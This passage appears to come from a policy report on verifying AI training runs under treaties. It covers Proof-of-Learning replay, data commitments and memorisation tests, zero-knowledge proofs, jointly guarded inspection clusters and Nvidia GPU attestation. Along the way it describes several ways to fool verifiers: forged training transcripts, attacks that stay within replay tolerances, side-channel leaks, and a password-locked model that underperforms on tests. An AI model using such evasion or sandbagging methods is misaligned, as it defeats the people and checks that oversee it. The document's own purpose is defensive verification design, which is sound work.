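2. The verifier tests whether the first checkpoint looks like a random starting point. If the run began from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The prover can keep its data private until this moment, and then has to reveal only the data for the chosen segments.
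4. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings.
5. It accepts the segment if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where W is the later checkpoint as the prover reported it, W′ is the recomputed version, and δ is a tolerance fixed in advance.

Jia and colleagues re-run the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who takes shortcuts usually leaves a large jump somewhere. The chance of catching a forgery is easier to calculate if the verifier picks segments at random. If a fraction b of the segments is false and a re-run always exposes a false one, the probability that n random re-runs find nothing is (1 − b)^n. A verifier who re-runs 59 random segments therefore has a 95 per cent chance of catching a transcript in which one segment in twenty is false, however long the run was.

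Under a treaty, the verifier would also re-run training from the last checkpoint before a snapshot up to the snapshot, and compare the result with the shard. This links the shard to the transcript. The re-run can only approximate the logged values, so this comparison needs a tolerance too.

### Why a replay does not match exactly

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the machine adds from left to right and rounds each time, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A GPU, the processor most AI training runs on, divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models divide it differently. The resulting differences are tiny at first and grow over the run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava,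 Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports training the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, while runs on different types gave clearly different models.

The weak point of Proof-of-Learning is its tolerance, which has to be wide enough to accept an honest prover whose hardware differs from the verifier's. A dishonest prover can exploit that margin. Within two years, other researchers had published ways to forge transcripts that the original scheme would accept.

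Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which erases most of the differences between GPUs. Differences remain when two GPUs produce values on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounds values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, every pair among the three GPU types produced identical weights, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. Each side hashes its weights at every checkpoint, and if the final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. A judge then has to recompute only the short interval leading up to that checkpoint.

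In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs are the bigger obstacle. For GPT-2 they came to about 20 megabytes per step, and each step covered only 512 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, training this small model on ten trillion tokens would produce about 400 petabytes of logs. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged choices, so much smaller logs may be possible if someone can predict where the GPUs will diverge. All frontier training is also distributed, meaning that many chips share one run, and Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

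### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Even exact replay would not be enough for a treaty, because it only confirms that a transcript leads to certain weights. The verifier also needs to know that the prover's transcript is from the run that really took place. Shavit calls this requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A transcript is a spoof if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount. A protocol meets the requirement if it nearly always accepts the true transcript, the verifier's check takes at most time J, and no method that runs in less than time F can produce a spoof with a good chance of acceptance. A useful protocol has a small J and a very large F.

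The requirement is stricter than that of Proof-of-Learning in two respects. Jia and colleagues assumed a thief who has the finished model but doesn't know how it was trained, whereas a prover under a treaty has the complete true training record. Proof-of-Learning also counts as secure if forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training, because a thief could then train its own model with no more effort. But a state that wants a forbidden model might willingly do both, training the model and also forging a record to hide it.

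The verifier also has only one shard, so a forger might try to invent a different model around it. Shavit thinks this would be about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model, because the invented parts would need a believable training history too, but he offers this as an intuition, not a proof. He also thinks the verifier has an advantage, because the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. Verifiers could keep a secret collection of tests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear activity. Keeping the tests secret would be difficult if they run in a cluster that both parties guard, since the prover will want to examine any program that accesses its weights.

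### Fixing the data in advance

Forging a training record mainly relies on choosing its details after the run, and two of Shavit's countermeasures prevent this. First, the chip logs a hash of the data and settings before the run starts, so the prover cannot later pick a false dataset to fit the weights. Second, the prover must generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public formula. This prevents the prover from passing off half-trained weights as a random start, or reporting one long run as several short ones that each stay below a compute limit.

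Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined the two ideas by calculating the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number the prover may choose so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single character of the dataset changes the order completely, so a false dataset would imply an order that does not fit the checkpoints.

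To see whether the order fits, the verifier needs a cheap test it can apply to every checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found one in the way models memorise. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of data, and a model usually has a lower loss on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They define the memorisation of an item d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

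On average, M for each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, then slowly declined. Checkpoints a prover has made up do not show this pattern. The effect appeared in a version of GPT-2 that the team trained on 8.8 billion tokens and in published models of up to a billion weights. It was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when updates become small.

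The same measurements give an upper bound on how much of the declared data a prover can have skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose for each item over a segment and finds the level below which, say, 10 per cent of the held-out items fall. Skipped items behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should also fall below that level, while few items that the model trained on should. If 3 per cent of the declared items fall below it, the prover can have skipped at most 0.03/0.10, or 30 per cent, of the declared items. A verifier can run these tests on 1 per cent of the data, using 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. It would still re-run any segments that look suspicious, which takes more compute.

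Hidden additions are harder to find, because a verifier cannot test for the memorisation of data it has never seen. Large additions can be detected in other ways. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent computer code to one segment of ordinary text, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and a re-run of that segment confirmed the difference. But they concede that a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection. This matters much less for a cap on total compute, which can tolerate small errors in the transcript, than for a ban on data about dangerous pathogens, which may fail if a small dataset slips through. Two years later Baker and colleagues still listed tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

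Reinforcement learning undermines the commitment more seriously, because the data do not exist when the run starts. The current weights generate each new batch, and a dishonest prover could select or alter it after seeing those weights. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrive in large instalments by calculating a new seed for each, but they say their method does not cover reinforcement learning. A developer could still commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, and the verifier could regenerate some of the model's answers from a checkpoint. The replay problem would then affect text generation as well as training, because a tiny numerical difference can change a word and everything after it.

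### OVIG and the tolerance for different hardware

Two systems from 2026 reduce the resources needed for random checks. One, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is designed for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt an existing model. The provider saves the model's weights at regular intervals and publishes a hash of the whole sequence before a public random number selects which intervals a committee of auditors will replay.

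The auditors compare gradients because tampering can affect them more than it affects the weights. They calculate the gradient at the provider's endpoint and at their own, using the same batch of data, and look at the whole spread of differences. A single overall distance could hide a change concentrated in a few weights. To measure how much difference arises without tampering, Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They set the limit at three times the largest differences they saw.

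The system rejected every interval in which the provider took a short cut, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using lower-precision arithmetic. The team also tried an attack designed to change particular predictions while staying within the verifier's limits. It never succeeded against OVIG. It succeeded every time against a Proof-of-Learning-style distance test on the language model Qwen3-4B when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, and 86 per cent of the time against a version of the memorisation test. These comparisons were of single tests, not complete systems, but they suggest that a verifier who spaces out checkpoints to save storage should not rely on the distance between weights.

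In a modelled run of a million steps, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart and five auditors checking 5 per cent of the intervals, total computation rose by 14.3 per cent. The provider trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. The wide checkpoint spacing cut the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to about 46 gibibytes.

False alarms could be a problem. When Su and colleagues reused a limit under changed conditions, it wrongly rejected 0.055 per cent of honest intervals on average and 1.1 per cent in the worst case, a switch to a different dataset. One rejected interval fails the whole audit, and the modelled audit covers 25 intervals. If errors are independent, an honest provider would fail about one audit in 70 at the average rate and about one in four at the worst-case rate. Developers would have to recalibrate the limit whenever they changed the data substantially.

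OVIG deters cheating by taking a deposit from the provider, who loses it if an audit finds an altered interval. A single altered interval has a 95 per cent chance of not being audited, but for the modelled run a deposit of about $493 is still enough to make cheating unprofitable. No deposit would deter a government that expects a military advantage, so a treaty would need a higher audit rate. The system also requires most of the auditors to be honest, and it does not hide the data from them.

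### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September, move the replay onto the prover's own machines while the run is in progress. They wrote the system for machine-learning research, where few readers can afford to repeat an expensive run. At each step the software records:

- a compact summary of the weights and of the optimiser state (running figures that many training methods use to size the next update), both before and after the step;
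- a hash of the batch of data;
- a random number, calculated from these entries and a secret, that decides whether to repeat the step at once.

The software checks 1 per cent of the training steps by repeating them. The trainer commits to each step's result before learning whether that step will be checked, so it cannot cheat only on the unchecked steps. Each entry in the record contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that expires after one use, which prevents later editing. The weights are summarised by multiplying them by a fixed set of random directions. This is fast enough to do at every step, and a hidden change to the weights must either alter the summary or affect a great many weights. An outsider can check the finished record on a single ordinary processor core.

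If every falsified step would fail a replay, a prover who falsifies k steps escapes detection with probability 0.99^k. The chance of detection is then 63 per cent for 100 falsified steps and 99 per cent for about 460. The system also catches undeclared additions of data, which the memorisation test misses. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the 2-billion-weight model, trained on two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

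A verifier can also search the record for any passage it already knows and confirm that the passage was absent from the training data. This is close to what an inspector would want under a treaty that bans a list of biological sequences, although an exact search would miss a sequence that the prover had stored in another form. The record also reveals some information about the data, because anyone who holds it can test whether a particular text was included.

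All of this depends on the program that runs the checks and signs the record. It runs on a computer the prover controls, and its only protection is obfuscation, which scrambles the code to hide the keys and the logic. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the record. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, but it is weak protection against the government hackers that Shavit wants to withstand, who could study the program for months. Attestation by the chip could replace obfuscation, in which case the record would be as trustworthy as the chip. The paper's formal security proof assumes a stronger replacement, a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, but the team chose obfuscation for speed.

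### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting auditors or hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *zkDL* (2023) claims to introduce the first such proof for training deep neural networks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews later systems and measures where their overhead arises.

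The prover first rewrites a training step as equations between whole numbers. It then commits to the weights and all intermediate results with short codes similar to hashes. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of very long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n rounds of random questions, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. For functions that are hard to express as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. A false answer anywhere will almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

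Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one system needed 122 to 249 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, and that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step used 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

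Progress has still been quick. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one step of an image model with 10 million weights. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer systems handle models hundreds of times larger in less time.

Proving only a random sample of training steps could reduce the computation further. If the ratio of a thousand held for full training, proving one step in a thousand would double the computation a run needs. The chance of detection would reach 90 per cent only if the prover falsified about 2,300 steps, so sampling would expose a largely invented transcript but not a brief deviation. Another shortcut is to prove something about the finished model instead of its history. One system that Xia and colleagues review shows that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor, and the computation required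 does not depend on the length of the training. This would suit a cap on dangerous skills, but it cannot show which data the model learned from.

The proofs also protect some secrets better than others. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the data, gradients and optimiser state, and reveals only hashes, totals and whether the run kept to a stated policy. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally expose the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof covers. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

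### The distance to frontier training

Liu and Sharma measured their 2-billion-weight model over about 100 million tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is about 50 million times as much. Choi and colleagues used four GPUs and Liu and Sharma used two, while a frontier run uses many thousands of chips, which exchange data constantly and sometimes fail mid-run. Only a test on a large cluster could show whether a replay stays close enough to the original under those conditions.

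Replay by an outside verifier also takes a lot of compute at this scale. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^27 FLOP. Each segment between checkpoints then takes 10^24 FLOP, which would keep a cluster of 1,000 H100s busy for about 12 days at full speed, and the verifier would have to re-run dozens of segments. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same cluster could re-run a segment in less than three hours. But checkpoints of this kind can take up terabytes each, and at 10 terabytes each they would fill an exabyte of storage.

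Choi and colleagues suggest a way to check a training run without storing closely spaced checkpoints for all of it. The verifier picks a segment, and the prover repeats it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints at much shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and the two continue until the segment is small enough to check independently. The prover's extra work is modest, but it must be able to reproduce its own run closely, so developers who expect such checks would have to make their training software repeatable from the start.

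Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. At a thousand times the compute of training, proving every step of a 30-day run would occupy the same cluster for 82 years. A June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argues in its title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma class it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. For the next few years, random replay is the more realistic method for large models, but it requires someone other than the prover to handle the secret weights and data during the replay.

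## Checking secret records in a jointly guarded cluster

A verifier needs the real checkpoints, data and code to replay part of a training run, but no prover will send those to a rival. Under most proposals, the replay would therefore run in a trusted cluster that both sides guard and that releases only the results.

### From hashes to a verdict

Shavit describes how the check would proceed once the prover has reported the hashes of its snapshots and transcripts:

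1. The verifier picks the segments to replay and a random sample of the training data. It sees only hashes at this stage, so it knows which items it has picked but not what they contain. To help it choose the segments, the prover may have to disclose how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints.
2. At the cluster, the verifier enters the chosen hashes and the prover enters the records. The cluster hashes the records and confirms that they match.
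3. The cluster replays the segments and outputs a pass if the checks succeed. A fail leads to an investigation.
4. Once the transcript has passed, the cluster tests whether the run kept the rules. It might search the sampled data for banned material or measure the finished model's score on a benchmark.

The sample size limits what the last step can find. If one item in 10,000 is banned, the cluster has to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one banned item.

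### Who guards the machines

The verifier wants the cluster to calculate correctly, while the prover wants its secrets to stay inside, so Baker and colleagues divide the duties accordingly. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips and other equipment. The prover controls everything that could carry information out. People it trusts manage an outer room around the machines, where they block cables and radio signals, perhaps with a large metal enclosure called a Faraday cage. They also check departing operators for storage devices and make sure the screens show only what they should. Someone might still bribe a guard, but the prover already runs that risk in its own data centres.

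With this division, neither side has to trust the other's equipment completely. If the verifier's chips secretly copied the weights, the copy would still have to get past the prover's guards. Those guards could hold back a result but not change it without access to the machines. However, a chip or drive might still contain the prover's data, so the verifier cannot safely be allowed to take its equipment home and has to look for tampering on site.

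Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose shared control instead. A third country or an international institution would own a neutral data centre. Both sides would inspect the building and its hardware and then monitor them continuously, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. After each check, the facility would delete the prover's records in a way that both sides could confirm.

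The host country could still seize the building by force, so Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy every device there that can store data. Several facilities in different countries would reduce any one host's influence and allow a second check of a disputed result. Cutting the facility off from outside networks would make theft harder, but it would also block the signals each side uses to monitor the other, so both would depend more on their staff inside.

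Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public, robust solution to the security problems. They add that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A facility used only for verification should be easier to defend because it can do without most outside connections. Scher and Thiergart still call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects governments would need to start early.

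### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would also reveal details of its design. Weapons laboratories therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed device that analyses the measurement internally and shows the inspector only a red or green light.

The device can apply two kinds of test. The attribute method checks for agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium, its grade and a minimum mass. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this method from 1996 to 2002. The template method compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. It is harder to fool, but the inspectors must be convinced that the reference warhead was genuine, and someone has to store the recording, which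 is secret.

Both methods have counterparts in the trusted cluster. Testing whether a model scores below a set limit on a benchmark is an attribute check. Comparing a replayed segment with a logged shard is more like a template check, and the verifier has more reason to trust the reference because the prover's chip logged its hash during the run.

Britain and Norway began joint trials of warhead inspection in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and British participants played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. The partners also built an information barrier together. Trust in the shared equipment was a central difficulty, because whichever side had last been alone with the device could have altered it. The inspectors needed to know that nobody had rigged it to show a pass, and the hosts needed to know that it recorded nothing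 beyond the result. The best remedy was a simple device that both sides designed and understood. If they build several copies, the inspectors can take apart one chosen at random and use another for the measurement.

The wider record of nuclear inspection is encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, superpower arsenals and nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed secret facilities. States also accepted inspectors close to sensitive sites. Baker concludes that concerns about secrecy would be manageable for AI too, if someone first develops secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. He also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one; the superpowers,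 for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. By that logic, the first trusted clusters should check models whose loss would do little harm.

The comparison is weakest on the equipment. A radiation detector does one job with electronics simple enough to examine part by part. A trusted cluster has to run changing programs on some of the most complex chips ever made, and Harack and colleagues report that nobody can verify the whole structure of such a chip without destroying it. The prover also writes the records that the cluster examines and can design them to fool the tests, whereas nobody can change the physics of plutonium. A leak would also do more harm, because anyone who stole the weights would have a working model, while a recording of a warhead's radiation can't be used as a weapon.

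### How much a yes-or-no answer can reveal

Each yes-or-no result reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes, so copying it through these results would take about 44 million years, even if the cluster released a thousand a day. A strict limit on output therefore protects the weights well, regardless of what the tests compute inside the cluster.

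The limit protects small secrets much less. Harack and colleagues give the example of a military model that analyses images. A verifier could slip in a test of whether the model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and a single bit would expose a weakness in the prover's forces. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, so a series of tests for particular algorithms could gradually reveal how a developer trains its models. Encryption keys are also small, often only 256 bits long. A thief who had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights would need just 256 answers about the key to decrypt it, so the prover should keep such keys out of reach of the tests.

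Information can also leak through the timing of results and through electricity use, neither of which is captured by counting the results. If the cluster may release a result in any one of 1,024 different seconds, the choice of second can carry another ten bits. Releasing results at fixed times would close this channel. Leaks through electricity use are harder to prevent. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a GPU even when it runs in a hardware-protected mode. The prover would therefore have to keep detailed power readings inside the building or release only averages over longer periods.

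A prover that knows the tests can also protect its secrets by running them in its own facilities and predicting the results, as Baker and colleagues point out. If the cluster then outputs exactly the expected passes, the results contain no hidden message, and any other output is a reason to stop and investigate. But a prover that can predict every result can also prepare its records to pass.

### Open or secret tests

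Secret tests catch more cheating because the prover cannot train a model to pass them. They would have to catch a trick described by Harack and colleagues, in which training code makes a model perform poorly unless the prompt contains a hidden password. The model would stay below a limit on dangerous skills in every ordinary test, and the prover could unlock its full abilities later. The verifier might find the password by examining the training code and data, but these are among the prover's most sensitive secrets.

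Baker and colleagues suggest placing the secret test inside a program that both sides have read and approved. This program could let the test query the model but not read individual weights, and would release only a pass or fail result. The prover would then know the limit on what a test could reveal, even without seeing the test's questions. But this would not stop the camouflage question, because a single pass or fail result is enough to answer it.

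To guard against such questions, the prover needs some assurance about what a secret test is for. Harack and colleagues propose that the verifier declare the purpose of each test, and that the cluster run other programs to check whether the test fits the declaration. Experts from neutral countries could also read the test. Someone would have to check those other programs too, and Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem. The prover could refuse any test, but refusing one that seemed reasonable would look like an admission of guilt.

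Human inspectors could notice things that fixed programs miss. In one version of the scheme, they would study selected records inside the neutral facility and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Because the facility cannot wipe their memories afterwards as it can a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider banning inspectors from working for any state or major AI company for some years or, in extreme cases, having them live in isolation. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, because they can design new tests as they go and the facility can erase what they have learned. Both sides would then have to trust the agent, which is itself a complex program.

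### Finding chips that both sides accept

Replay is most accurate on the type of chip used for the original training, so Shavit suggests one trusted cluster for each type. That is difficult when the prover's chips come from a supplier the verifier distrusts. For example, an American verifier checking a model trained on Huawei chips might fear that they contain a hidden backdoor that recognises certain data and returns the answer the prover wants.

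Baker and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. The verifier could use processors and network equipment from its own suppliers for everything except the AI calculations. It could also have the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, then check that the two kinds of chip give similar results. A backdoor could then change the results only slightly, although small changes can matter if the tolerance is wide. Finally, the verifier could imitate the prover's chip in software. One expert told them that this takes about 10,000 times as long as using the chip, so one second of work would take almost three hours and the method would suit only spot checks.

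Chips also go out of date, so to check a run years later, the cluster would need working chips of the old type or software that reproduces their behaviour. Shavit expects compatible clusters to be hard to maintain and suggests moving most of the work back to the prover. The prover would recompute extra checkpoints in its own data centre, much as Choi and colleagues propose. The trusted cluster would only have to test the checkpoints' properties, such as whether the model's errors fall steadily from one to the next, so it could be smaller and would not need to train large models.

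### Keeping the records until inspection

Provers would have to keep transcripts for every run on a chip that the verifier might sample, not just their largest runs. Shavit points out that without a transcript, a verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small permitted run or a large forbidden one.

Records of how people use a model are even more sensitive, since they can include medical details or classified intelligence. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Storage itself is cheap. In an example by Baker and colleagues, storing text for a month costs about 0.02 per cent as much as processing it with a model of 70 billion weights. To limit the privacy risk, they suggest keeping usage records for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small customers.

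The prover could also keep only a random sample of its records, but it must not control which ones are chosen. If the rule were to keep only records whose hash ends in three zeros, the prover could fill the sample with harmless records by making tiny changes to each one until its hash ended that way, which would take about 1,000 attempts per record. Baker and colleagues prefer to have the prover send the verifier hashes of all its records, and the verifier then randomly chooses which records the prover must keep.

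Deleting records early protects users but limits later investigation. The hashes take up almost no space, so the verifier can keep them for decades, but it can't use them to check anything about the run once the prover has deleted the records. An agreement would have to set the storage period in advance. Otherwise, a prover under suspicion could claim that the deletion was routine.

### What a failed check would expose

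A failed check puts pressure on the prover to reveal more. Baker and colleagues list the possible responses in order of severity. The verifier could ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control, and then examine the suspicious chips or records more closely. If doubts remained, the tests could release more than a yes or no, though even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. In the end, the verifier's staff might read the prover's code, which would defeat the purpose of the cluster. In an emergency, the verifier could also demand that the prover shut down its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour, so shutting down 100,000 of them for a week would waste about $34 million of computing time.

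Honest provers will face some of these demands. At the average error rate for the replay system OVIG, a large developer audited 1,000 times a year would have about 14 false alarms to explain. A second replay would probably resolve most of them, but the two sides need to agree on that procedure before the first failure, while neither knows which side it will favor.

If a dishonest verifier supplies and operates the machines, as Baker and colleagues describe, it could even rig them to fail an honest record and then demand to see the code. The prover's best protection would be the right to have another cluster repeat the check on equipment the verifier did not supply. The several neutral facilities that Harack and colleagues propose would make this possible.

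### Trials with private models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a first trial of parts of the arrangement with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used confidential computing, a protected mode built into some chips, to run safety evaluations without exposing private information. Anthropic and OpenMined are from a country friendly to Britain, so the pilot did not test whether rival states would accept a shared machine.

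Companies have also let government officials inspect secret source code in tightly controlled rooms, and Harack and colleagues mention Microsoft and Huawei as examples. Huawei's arrangement with Britain is the closer precedent for rivals, since a Chinese company opened its code to a government that was wary of it. But the inspectors were reading code for network equipment, which is far less valuable to a thief than the weights of a leading AI model.

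A trial between rival states would need stronger protection than the British pilot. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to protect such evaluations from a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. Guards and walls around the cluster would partly offset this weakness, because an attacker would first have to reach the chips.

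## What Nvidia's AI chips can already attest

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature was meant for customers who process secret data on rented machines. Before a hospital sends patient records to a rented GPU, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and that the cloud company cannot read what runs on it. The chip shows this through attestation, and a verifier could use the same evidence to judge a prover's chips. However, the hospital has to guard only against a cloud company, while a treaty verifier has to guard against a prover that owns the attesting chips and may be a government.

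### From a fused key to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process on the H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. The GPU works together with a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the Intel or AMD processor keeps hidden from the machine's operator. The process runs as follows:

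1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can use this key. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as its own.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program that nobody can alter begins the secure boot. Each piece of firmware has to carry Nvidia's signature before the chip will run it.
3. The chip measures its firmware, which means that it hashes each part. It combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key, which it uses only to sign reports.
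4. The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on session keys, which encrypt the data that passes between them.
5. The verifier requests a report. In a standard attestation protocol, the request includes a fresh random number that the signed answer must contain, so the prover cannot send an old report.
6. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, which hold hashes of its firmware and settings. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
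7. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the reporting key, through the chip's own identity, to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
8. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the report.
9. The Intel or AMD processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine. Once both reports pass, the owner of a secret model can send the key that decrypts it.

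Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the chip accepts no computing work until its attestation succeeds. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks the GPU and CPU reports together. This check usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow later work.

The verifier depends on Nvidia to create the identity key, sign the firmware, publish the correct hashes and decide which certificates remain valid. A matching hash shows that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but outsiders cannot read most of that firmware, so the verifier also has to trust Nvidia's account of what it does.

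### What Hopper and Blackwell protect

An H100 in confidential mode uses a firewall to block the rest of the computer from the protected part of its memory. The chip does not encrypt its own memory, because it needs the data in readable form to calculate. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to read it directly and would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia says the mode is not meant to resist such sophisticated physical attacks.

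Gu and colleagues tested another part of the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million positions in the space that holds the chip's control settings. In confidential mode, all but 0.2 per cent returned zeros. However, 1,042 still returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what they mean. The researchers also found that some management commands travel with readable labels. A hostile operator could watch these commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The leaks they confirmed expose patterns of activity, not the weights.

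Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves these links unencrypted. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, although the equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain. The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for the links and can protect up to eight GPUs as a group. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this mode in August 2025. A user later confirmed in another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that it worked on eight B200 chips with a newer driver.

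| What needs protection | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | Firewall | Firewall |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encryption | Encryption |
| Links between the GPUs in one server | No encryption in the eight-GPU mode | Encryption for up to eight GPUs |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the B200's memory as encrypted in its introduction, but omits memory from its detailed list of what the chip encrypts. It is safer to assume that Blackwell, like Hopper, relies on the firewall and the packaging to protect its memory.

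A frontier training run uses far more than eight GPUs, so data must also pass between servers. In confidential mode, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, as they usually do, so the data must go through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries only about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, VentureBeat reports, but a rack is still a small part of a cluster with 100,000 chips.

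### What confidential mode costs in speed

Developers would be reluctant to leave confidential mode on if it slowed their work much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200s by running the same jobs with the mode on and off. The table gives the loss in output per second for models that answer users and the extra time per step for training.

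| Model | Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Answering, with adapted software | 1 | −0.2 to 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Answering | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answering, with standard software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
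| In-house model, about 43 billion weights, only some active at a time | Training | 8 | 11% |
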